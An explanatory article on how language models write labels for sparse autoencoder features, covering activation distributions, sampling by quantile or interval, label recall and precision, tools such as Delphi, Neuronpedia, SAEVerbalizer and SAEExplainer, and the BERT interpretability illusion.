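# Labelling sparse autoencoder features with language models, and why a label can fail at lower activations

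## Sparse autoencoder features and their range of activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts, called features, from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Each feature is inactive on most text and active to varying degrees on the rest. Researchers hope that the texts that activate a feature share something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Because people can't label millions of features by hand, a second language model usually writes a short description, or label, for each feature from examples of text that activate it.

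A feature's description depends heavily on which examples it is based on. Writing on Anthropic's interpretability site in 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner still describe looking at the examples that activate a feature most strongly as the standard way to characterise it. But these examples show only a small part of what the feature does, and a label that fits them may fit few others.

### From neurons to features

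A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation vector, and the model uses these vectors to predict the next token.

In many layers, each number in the list corresponds to one neuron. Individual neurons can be hard for people to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and call a unit that responds to one kind of thing monosemantic.

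A likely cause is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature corresponds to its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activation vectors. A 512-dimensional space can contain only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any additional features must overlap with others and interfere. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the network can still benefit from the extra features if each feature is active only rarely, because the interference then stays small enough.

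### The encoder and the reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder computes the activation of feature i on a token whose activation vector is x:

```
f_i(x) = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )_i
```

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_d from x, multiplies the result by row i of the weight matrix W_e, and adds that feature's own bias from b_e. ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one alone. Every feature therefore has an activation on every token, and that activation is either zero or some positive number. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from these numbers:

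```
x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i
```

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one, and b is a fixed offset, which Bricken and colleagues set equal to b_d. A feature with an activation of 6 adds six times its direction to the sum, and a feature at zero adds nothing.

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, where x̂ stands for the rebuilt vector:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)
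```

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, also called the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation. Activating a feature lowers the total loss only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most features stay at zero on any given token. ReLU alone would not achieve this because it removes negative values but lets small positive ones through, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. The directions must have length one because training could otherwise shrink all the activations and lengthen the directions to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

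The dictionaries range from thousands to millions of features. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

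Two later designs change the rule for setting an activation to zero. TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied it to GPT-4. JumpReLU, described in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), gives each feature a learned positive threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Both designs remove many weak activations, but the ones that remain still range from weak to strong.

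### How a feature's activations are distributed

In a large body of text run through the subject model (the language model under study), a given feature's activation is zero on nearly every token. The features in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary are typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. In Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, so the average feature in the smallest dictionary is active on fewer than 3 tokens in 10,000. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how far features depend on the random seed used in training, reports somewhat higher averages of 0.44% of tokens for stable features and 0.18% for unstable ones.

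The entries above zero are also very unevenly distributed, typically with a great many close to zero and a thin tail extending to the maximum. Weak and strong activations can also fall on different kinds of text, as Bricken and colleagues found for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and drops to 25% where the feature is barely active. Even 25% is nearly two hundred times the base rate, so the weak activations are far from random. Some of the other 75% may be errors in the test used to identify Arabic script, which counts punctuation shared with other scripts as non-Arabic.

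The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about a thousand of the feature's activations on a scale from 0, where the description is irrelevant to the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the activating text. Opus rated all the strong activations highly. A LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the same chart to examine the bulk of the distribution. It reported that the median activation was rated "irrelevant" and that the label fitted fewer than 10% of activations, a rough figure estimated by eye from the graph. The two readings are consistent with the same data but differ over which activations a label should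 describe.

Bricken and colleagues argue for giving strong activations more weight when interpreting a feature. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is close to proportional to its activation, so a correct explanation of the strong activations covers most of what the feature does to the model's predictions. They add that most of the Arabic feature's total activation, summed over tokens, comes from Arabic text, but they concede that for deeper models the argument rests on conjecture and heuristics. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that deleting weak activations harms the model's predictions, though less than deleting strong ones does.

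Some features keep a similar meaning at lower activations. Cunningham and colleagues plotted a feature that responds to apostrophes and found that its weaker activations were mostly on other punctuation, which is related. The single dimension of the activation vector that best represented apostrophes was much less consistent, responding to different things at different strengths.

### Quantiles and intervals

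To sample examples beyond the top ones, researchers commonly divide a feature's activation range in one of two ways. Activation quantiles rank the activating examples by strength and split them into groups of equal size, so a decile holds a tenth of them. Activation intervals split the range between zero and the feature's maximum into bands of equal width, regardless of how many examples fall in each. Because the distribution of activations is usually very skewed, the two methods produce very different samples.

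As a hypothetical example, a feature might be active on 1,000 tokens, with a maximum activation of 10 and 900 activations below 2. The top ten examples would then be 1% of the activations. Each decile would hold 100 activations, so the lowest nine deciles would all lie below 2 and the top decile would cover the range from 2 to 10. If that feature's activation range were instead divided into ten intervals of equal width, the two intervals below 2 would hold 900 activations and the other eight would share the remaining 100.

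Now suppose that the feature's label fits every activation from 2 upwards and none below. A reader who checks it against ten texts will see one of the following, provided that no interval is empty:

| How the ten texts are chosen | Texts below 2 | Texts at 2 or above | Texts that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten strongest | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| One from each interval | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| One from each decile | 9 | 1 | 10% |

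The label fits 10% of the activations. Both lower rows come from a sample that "covers the full range", but the label looks good in one and very poor in the other. Both sampling schemes are valid. Sampling by interval represents each level of strength fairly, which helps to locate where the meaning changes, and it ensures that rare strong activations are included. Sampling by decile gives a fair view of the occasions on which the feature is active. A result from intervals can be read as a share of activations only after each interval is weighted by the number of examples in it.

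Another weakness of intervals is that their boundaries depend on the single text with the highest activation. If the dataset grows and one new token reaches an activation of 20, every interval doubles in width and the lowest one then contains all 900 weak activations, while the deciles hardly change.

Bricken and colleagues divided the range of activations into 11 evenly spaced intervals when a human judge scored their features, to avoid looking only at the highest activations. The public pages for Claude 3 Sonnet's features also show samples from evenly spaced intervals. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests adding the percentage of activations that each interval contains, so that readers could tell whether a sample that looks consistent represents half of the feature's activity or only a small fraction of it.

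### What a label claims

A label may be only a few words long, but it makes a claim about every token in every text. The feature is active when the described thing is present, and inactive otherwise. Each half of the claim has its own measure:

- Label recall is the share of a feature's activating examples that its label correctly predicts to be active.
- Label specificity is the share of non-activating examples that the label correctly predicts to be inactive.

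In the invented case, the label's recall is 10%. Its specificity may well be perfect, since a narrow description seldom predicts activity where there is none. A label drawn from top examples tends to have low recall but high specificity when the feature activates more weakly on other things. The LessWrong post illustrates the practical problem with an alarm that shuts a system down when its "code error" feature is too active. If most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with code errors, the alarm goes off when there is no error. If the operator raises the threshold to prevent this, the alarm misses some real errors.

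A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" covers all of those activations, so its recall is perfect, but it also predicts activity on every other "stop". Specificity barely reflects this error on ordinary text, because features are so rarely active. If a feature activates on 1,000 of a million tokens, and a label correctly predicts all 1,000 but wrongly adds 9,000 more, its specificity is 99.1%, although nine out of ten of its positive predictions are wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore use precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. A tester who still uses specificity has to choose non-activating examples that are hard to tell from the activating ones.

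A label can lack specificity even when it accurately describes the activating text. The Arabic feature does not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature activates there instead. "Arabic script" is a sensible label for the first feature, but it wrongly predicts activity on those tokens.

The vocabulary in this literature is easy to misread. Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, use "specificity" to mean that the described thing is usually present when the feature is active. This is label recall as defined above. For the Arabic feature, label recall is 81% over all activations, 98% among the strong ones and 25% among the weakest.

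An interpretability illusion across activation ranges occurs when a unit seems to encode one simple concept only because the reader has examined one part of its range, most often the top. Bricken and colleagues warned that many neurons look monosemantic in their top examples but are polysemantic at lower activations. The same illusion can occur with sparse autoencoder features.

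## How a language model writes a label

The explainer is the language model that writes a feature's label. It usually gets no information about the feature except the chosen examples, so its label is unlikely to cover kinds of text that don't appear in them.

### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

The method was first used to label neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to sparse autoencoder features later in 2023.

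*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team chose its examples. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, it kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token, or one excerpt in 12,000. The team then gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list, with one token and its activation per line, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

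OpenAI scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, then comparing the predictions with the real values. Over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. The vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, which covers only the top of the activation range. More capable models wrote descriptions that scored higher on average, but even GPT-4's scored lower than those written by people. Scores also rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

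*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept it names. Even the descriptions with the best scores had high error rates by that standard. Readers can look for such errors because OpenAI released excerpts from several activation quantiles and a random sample, along with the excerpts with the highest activations.

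### Marking the text instead of listing numbers

The list format takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone, and it is hard to read because numbers, including all the zeros, interrupt every sentence. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats. One put square brackets around the strongly activating tokens in the text. Another listed those tokens after the plain text. The other two combined brackets and lists, and one of them included activation values. These formats reduced the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to between 886 and 1,360.

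Five authors then rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average rating rose from 3.49 for the original format to 4.31 for plain text with a list. With GPT-4, the averages were 4.37 and 4.40, a difference well within the margin of error. A readable format therefore seems to matter most for weaker explainers. It also leaves room in the prompt for more examples.

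### One feature, step by step

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, used a similar format for sparse autoencoder features. They labelled features from Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, usually with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer.

The team first ran 10 million tokens of text through the subject model in windows of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature was active. A feature that is active on one token in a million would activate only about ten times in a sample of this size. In Gemma's dictionary of 131,000 features, an average of 15% per layer never activated, and 30%, including those, activated no more than 200 times. The short windows were part of the problem. With windows of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoders, only 5% of the features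 never activated. The choice of text also mattered, since only 1% never activated on the Pile, a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, even with the short windows.

The team then selects 40 examples of 32 tokens each for every feature. The active tokens can be anywhere in an example. Following Bricken and colleagues, the team samples them from different activation quantiles, not only from the top.

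Double angle brackets enclose the active tokens in each example, and a list of their strengths follows the text. The explainer's prompt includes a few worked examples. One contains "and he was <<over the moon>> to find", with strengths of 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". Two others mark "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in the same way. The sample answer given for these is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

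The feature to be labelled comes after these examples. In the case Paulo and colleagues use to illustrate the pipeline, three of the five shortened texts contain the word "return": "will return to about its", "will contractively return" and "and a return of responsibility". The other two are "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". No single word covers all five, so the label has to be more general. The explainer begins its label with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and adds that these often indicate a return, a reversal or some other shift.

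The label covers all five texts, but its opening words are much broader than needed. All five texts are about going back, whereas "directional movement" also includes climbing a staircase. The full set of 40 examples may have justified the wider wording. If it did not, the label also fits many texts on which the feature is zero.

Other labels from the same pipeline vary just as much in precision. A feature in layer 5 of Gemma has a label about feminine third-person pronouns and nouns that indicate a female presence. A feature in layer 0 has a label about proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers almost all nouns.

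### A prompt that asks for one pattern

Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer to keep its label short and not to list possible interpretations. They also tell it that uninformative examples need not be mentioned. These instructions suit a feature with one meaning. If a feature is strongly active on one kind of text and weakly active on an unrelated kind, the instructions favour a label that names a single concept, and the explainer may leave out the examples that don't fit. A label can therefore describe only part of the activation range even when the explainer has received examples from all of it.

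The explainer doesn't always follow its instructions. One published label uses "or" to join buffers and cushions with "Buffy", the television character. But such labels are exceptions, so a researcher who suspects that a feature is polysemantic would do better to change the prompt to ask for separate meanings.

Short examples can also leave out context that a feature depends on. Suppose that a feature is active on a person's name only when the same person appeared a hundred tokens earlier. All 40 examples would show a name without the earlier mention, so "personal names" would be a natural but wrong label. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on long contexts, and they leave those features to future work. Longer examples would require either showing fewer of them or using a stronger explainer. Modest changes to the length made little difference to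 the average score, but a failure on a few features could easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds.

### Which choices improve the labels

The team tested its design choices on more than 500 features. A scorer model used each label for two tasks. In detection, it predicted which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicted whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Each feature had 100 activating examples, ten from each activation decile, and 100 non-activating ones, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The standard set-up used Llama 70B and 40 examples with their activation strengths shown, and each of the other rows changes one thing. The scores are medians.

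| Set-up | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Strengths hidden | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Human explainer | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raises the score by three points, but showing it 60 brings no further gain. Hiding the activation strengths lowers the score by about a point. Chain of thought, in which the explainer writes out its reasoning before the label, is slower and no better. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. In the standard set-up, the middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.67 to 0.86.

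Only using a small explainer does noticeable harm. Llama 8B scores four to six points below Llama 70B, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people do about as well as Llama 70B. The human labels cover only 100 features, and they did score higher in simulation, the test used by Bills and colleagues, with 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama 70B. Paulo and colleagues also note that they had tuned the prompt for Llama, so Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it. Still, if people score no higher in detection and fuzzing, a more capable explainer alone probably won't remove most of the remaining errors, which may come from the examples, the scorer or the features themselves.

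Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million features, which looks optimistic. With forty examples of 32 tokens per feature, a million features need at least 1.28 billion tokens, before counting the instructions and activation strengths. To keep the total to $200, a million tokens would have to cost less than 16 cents, but the team's own estimates for scoring imply about 34 cents for Llama 70B. EleutherAI earlier gave a cost of $1,300 for labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1, or nearly $870 per million, and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are far below the roughly $200,000 it gave for prior methods.

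### What Delphi and Neuronpedia show the explainer

Most people who use feature labels get them from a software library or a website. The examples used to write these labels depend on the tool's settings.

Paulo and colleagues released their pipeline as a library called Delphi. The documentation of what appears to be an early version, *automated interpretability*, includes a sample configuration with 40 examples of 32 tokens, ten quantiles, and "quantiles" as the method for choosing the explainer's examples. With those settings, the explainer receives examples from the whole activation range. Users can change the sampling method, and defaults can change between versions, so a label produced with Delphi isn't necessarily based on the full range.

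Neuronpedia is a public website where researchers can browse features along with their labels and activating texts. One labelling method it commonly uses, *oai_token-act-pair*, runs OpenAI's 2023 code, which Johnny Lin has modified to support newer models. According to the method's Neuronpedia page, it keeps the default prompts, so the explainer still receives lists of tokens and activations. These come from the feature's top-activating examples, according to *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

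The explainer has changed more often than the method. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *SAEExplainer* that Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, and they also obtained labels there from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, the form for requesting a new label on one GPT-2 feature's Neuronpedia page showed Claude Haiku 4.5. Some features have labels from several explainers. For one feature of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists "phrases introducing explanations or summarizing main points" from GPT-3.5 and "phrases that introduce or summarize key ideas" from GPT-4o-mini. Such agreement suggests that the labels fit the top examples, but two explainers that read only those examples can both miss the weaker activations.

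Neuronpedia also hosts the labels that Paulo and colleagues made for several Gemma and Llama dictionaries. Two labels on the site can therefore look alike even though one summarises the top examples and the other summarises a sample from the whole activation range. The first thing to check is the method's name, which the site prints beside the label.

Meng and colleagues also checked some of Neuronpedia's labels by hand. In a random sample of 200 features from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, 155 had no coherent pattern in their top examples. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label, or 11.5% of all 200 features. The rate may be quite different in other layers or models, but the result suggests that many labels describe a pattern that isn't clear even in the top examples.

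### SAEVerbalizer: labels from a feature's direction

Two methods from 2026 train an explainer specifically to label features. When the explainer writes a label, both methods insert the feature's direction, the vector d_i that the decoder uses to rebuild activity, into the explainer's activations. They don't give it any activating texts at this stage.

In SAEVerbalizer, the explainer reads a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:". At a chosen layer, Meng and colleagues change the activation vector h of each of the last four tokens:

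```
h' = h + α n d_i / ‖d_i‖
```

Here n is the average length of the original vectors at those tokens, and α is 0.2, so the inserted vector is always a fifth of that average length. The later layers process the result, and the explainer writes a label of at most 15 tokens.

An ordinary model can't do this reliably, so Meng and colleagues train the layers above the insertion point and freeze the ones below. The explainer learns to predict each feature's existing Neuronpedia label, token by token. Because these labels can be unreliable, another language model filters them first. It reads up to 12 of the feature's top examples and keeps the feature-label pair only if the examples share a clear pattern and the label describes it specifically. This leaves 12,000 to 48,000 pairs per autoencoder for training.

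Meng and colleagues measure success by how often a new label agrees with the filtered Neuronpedia label on features outside the training set. Their best explainer, built on Gemma 3 27B with features from layer 16, agreed on 52.3% of 1,000 features that met the training standard and 56.1% of 1,000 that met a stricter one. It agreed on 80.5% of 200 strictly filtered features from the low-numbered end of the dictionary, which the autoencoder's training favours. The same model without training scored between 1.2% and 2.5%. Smaller explainers and those working on later layers did much worse. For example, the 1B version scored 3.9% to 7.0% on layer 22 with 12,000 training pairs.

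Once trained, an explainer can label a new dictionary without another pass over a large body of text. The 27B version's labels agreed with 56.5% to 65.9% of the filtered labels for a different autoencoder on the same layer. With a simple linear map between models, it could also label features from the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3. It slightly outperformed an explainer trained on the 1B model's own features but did worse than one trained on the 4B model's.

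The agreement figures don't establish that the labels are correct, as the team acknowledges. The judge counts two labels as matching if one is a subset of the other. "Forever" and "lasting, enduring, eternal states" can therefore match, although they imply that very different texts activate the feature. As a result, the test can hardly detect labels that describe only part of a feature's range. SAEVerbalizer has probably learned to write such labels, because both its training labels and the filter rely on top examples. The filter also removes features without a single clear pattern, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method labels polysemantic features. Each result comes from a single training run, and all the tests use Gemma models.

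Using only the direction d_i to label a feature also gives no direct evidence that weak and strong activations occur on different kinds of text. The direction is the same whether the feature's activation is 0.1 or 10, and the encoder determines which texts produce which activation.

### SAEExplainer: labels that have to activate the feature

He and colleagues start in much the same way. They insert the direction after the explainer's second layer and train on 10,000 to 40,000 default Neuronpedia labels, depending on the model. They then add the feature's own activation as a signal that doesn't come from existing labels.

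For each of several thousand new features, the explainer writes six candidate labels. Another language model writes four texts to match each candidate, and He and colleagues run the texts through the subject model. A candidate's score is the highest activation from its four texts. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred label. The rejected label is the strongest candidate that scores at least 15% below the best, so it will often sound plausible too. If no candidate scores that low, the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected label. The team discards a feature if even its best candidate scores low or if all six score about the same.

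The explainer learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization, which minimises the following loss:

```
loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] )
```

In this formula, y_w is the preferred label and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the explainer assigns to a label, and π_ref is the same probability before this round of training. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in π. The loss falls as the preferred label becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. After one round, the improved explainer writes new candidate labels, usually for the same features, and the team trains it on those.

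The main test resembles the training signal. A language model writes ten new texts from each label, and the score is the share of texts that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. He and colleagues tested 300 unseen features per layer, with these results in the first of the two layers they chose for each model:

| Explainer | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 |
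|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia default) | 21.0% | 33.9% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% |

SAEExplainer comes first on all three models, though on Llama it leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by less than three points. The comparison with GPT-5 on Llama is slightly uncertain because the paper's significance test uses a score of 52.5% for GPT-5 instead of 54.5%. On two of the three models, GPT-5 and Claude do far better than GPT-4o-mini. A stronger explainer evidently can help, at least when it replaces a small model and the test is to produce strong activations.

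Activation feedback can correct errors in a label, as one Llama feature shows. GPT-5 labelled the feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a text written from that label produced no activation. SAEExplainer labelled it as film titles containing the word "Hates". A text with several invented titles of that kind reached an activation of 12.44, four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records.

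The explainer's activation vectors must be the same size as the subject model's, so He and colleagues build the explainer from the instruction-tuned version of the subject model. Constructing the preference pairs takes three or four hours per round on one high-end GPU for the 8B and 9B models, and about twice as long for the 27B model.

The signal also favours the top of the activation range, because a candidate's score comes from the single strongest activation it produces. He et al. found a related problem when they varied the number of candidates. With ten per feature instead of two, the labels were better at producing strong activations but worse at describing how the feature changes the subject model's output. They conclude that optimising for maximum activation narrows a label's meaning. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a label that mentions only the bridge could win every comparison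 in training and pass the main test, although the feature also activates more weakly on other bridges and monuments.

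## What people found when they read the examples

Before people used language models to label features, they read the top examples themselves. They ran a large dataset through a model, chose a neuron and looked for something its top examples had in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this method can give a clear answer that changes completely with the dataset.

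### One neuron with three apparent meanings

BERT is a language model from Google that turns text into vectors instead of generating new text. The team, also at Google, gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, the team kept one vector of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer and treated each position in the vector as a neuron. Each neuron has a value on every sentence, typically between −1 and 1, whereas a sparse autoencoder feature is zero on most text.

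On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to encode song titles. Its top examples included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the Wikipedia passages, the top examples were sentences about dated events, such as a football club holding talks about a new stadium on 16 June 2006 and a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top examples from the novels, characters took a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each set suggests a simple label that doesn't fit the other two.

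### Patterns in ten sentences

Many other neurons behaved the same way, so the team ran an annotation study to measure the effect. An annotator saw ten sentences at a time and noted any pattern that at least three of them shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

Some sets held the top examples of a randomly chosen neuron, some held the top examples of a random direction, and others were random draws from a collection. A random direction is a random vector in the same 768-dimensional space as the sentence vectors, and a sentence's activation along it is the dot product of the two. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or a random draw.

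| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences that fit the pattern (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

Top examples had patterns far more often than random sentences did, and the patterns covered more of the ten examples. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in a unit's top ten gives almost no reason to think the unit has a special role in the model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that individual neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

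Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns after the team merged those with the same meaning. This average may come from fewer than 25 different neurons. The paper's counts for the four collections add up to 25, which suggests that the team counted a neuron twice if it appeared in two collections.

A neuron whose top examples show different patterns in different text collections doesn't necessarily have several meanings. Quora has few accounts of air battles and novels have few questions about lyrics, so a neuron with one broad meaning could have top examples on different subjects in each collection. A label based on only one collection would still be much too narrow.

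### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, the geometry of BERT's vectors and the annotators.

The four collections occupy largely separate regions of the vector space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each collection and may have nothing in common.

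This doesn't explain why the top ten should show a pattern at all. The team's explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences for almost any direction may be neighbours that resemble one another. To test this, the team compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours in the whole collection. The overlap between the two sets of distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both values are so close to zero that it is hard to tell how much of the illusion comes from these local clusters.

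A few unusual sentences also turn up repeatedly among the top examples. In the Quora collection, the 1% of questions most distant from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. One question about a Dr. Dre song was a top example for 56 neurons. These outliers aren't the whole cause of the illusion, because it persisted when the team removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

Annotators can also see patterns that aren't there. One of the six found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions, although they didn't all judge the same sets. As a rough baseline for such errors, annotators reported a pattern in 19 of their 58 individual judgements of the random sets. A single annotator would therefore have found a pattern in about a third of those sets, compared with 14% when both annotators had to find one.

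Some of BERT's directions have a consistent meaning, and the team found them by looking at the whole activation range. For each neuron, it ranked the sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the token's count rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected from random ordering. This pattern held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, while independent random orderings would produce it for about one pair in 13 million.

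These trends may not be visible in the top ten examples. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the strongest examples can share something other than the concept that becomes steadily more common along the direction.

### Across datasets and across activation strengths

The BERT illusion and the failure of feature labels at lower activations both arise when a researcher reads only the top examples from one dataset and assumes they represent everything the unit does. The first becomes visible when the researcher reads top examples from a different dataset, and the second when they read examples with lower activations from the same dataset.

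Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections across all neurons and found that the activation ranges of the two top-ten sets overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every top example from one collection activated the neuron less strongly than every top example from the other. If the team had pooled the two collections, the weaker set would have fallen below the top ten, and readers would have found it only by looking further down the list.

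But reading examples from the full range of activations in one dataset doesn't protect against the illusion across datasets, because a feature may respond to something that the dataset doesn't contain. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets.

Their percentages can't be applied directly to sparse autoencoders, because they come from whole-sentence vectors and from neurons or random directions, while a sparse autoencoder learns directions that are active on few tokens. The results do show that a convincing set of top examples is weak evidence that a feature is more meaningful than a neuron, so researchers need other evidence.

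### Blind scores for features and neurons

Bricken and colleagues ran a human study of their one-layer model, using examples from all 11 equal-width intervals of each unit's activation range.

The annotator was Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, who had also helped to write the scoring rubric. The paper describes him as blinded, which presumably means that he didn't know whether a unit was a feature or a neuron. He first formed an interpretation from examples in all the intervals and from the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next. He then scored individual intervals in light of that interpretation:

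| What the annotator judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Whether the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| Whether the tokens made more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, whether their effects differ clearly in size from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because the one-point item doesn't apply when all the tokens made more likely fit the interpretation.

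Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about what it represented. The authors considered features with a score above 8 "quite interpretable", but called this judgement very subjective. Features also did better than neurons in an automated test in the same paper, in which Claude predicted activations from written explanations.

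This is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons in that model. It is weaker evidence that labels hold at low activations, because only five of the 14 points depend on the activating text. A weak interval in which nothing fits could still score 9, above the threshold, if the feature's strong examples make its meaning obvious and the tokens it makes more likely fit perfectly. An interval needs at least three of the five points for fit to reach 12, so the typical feature interval did fit reasonably well. But the median doesn't show how the worst intervals did, and because every interval counts equally, it doesn't measure the share of activations that fit.

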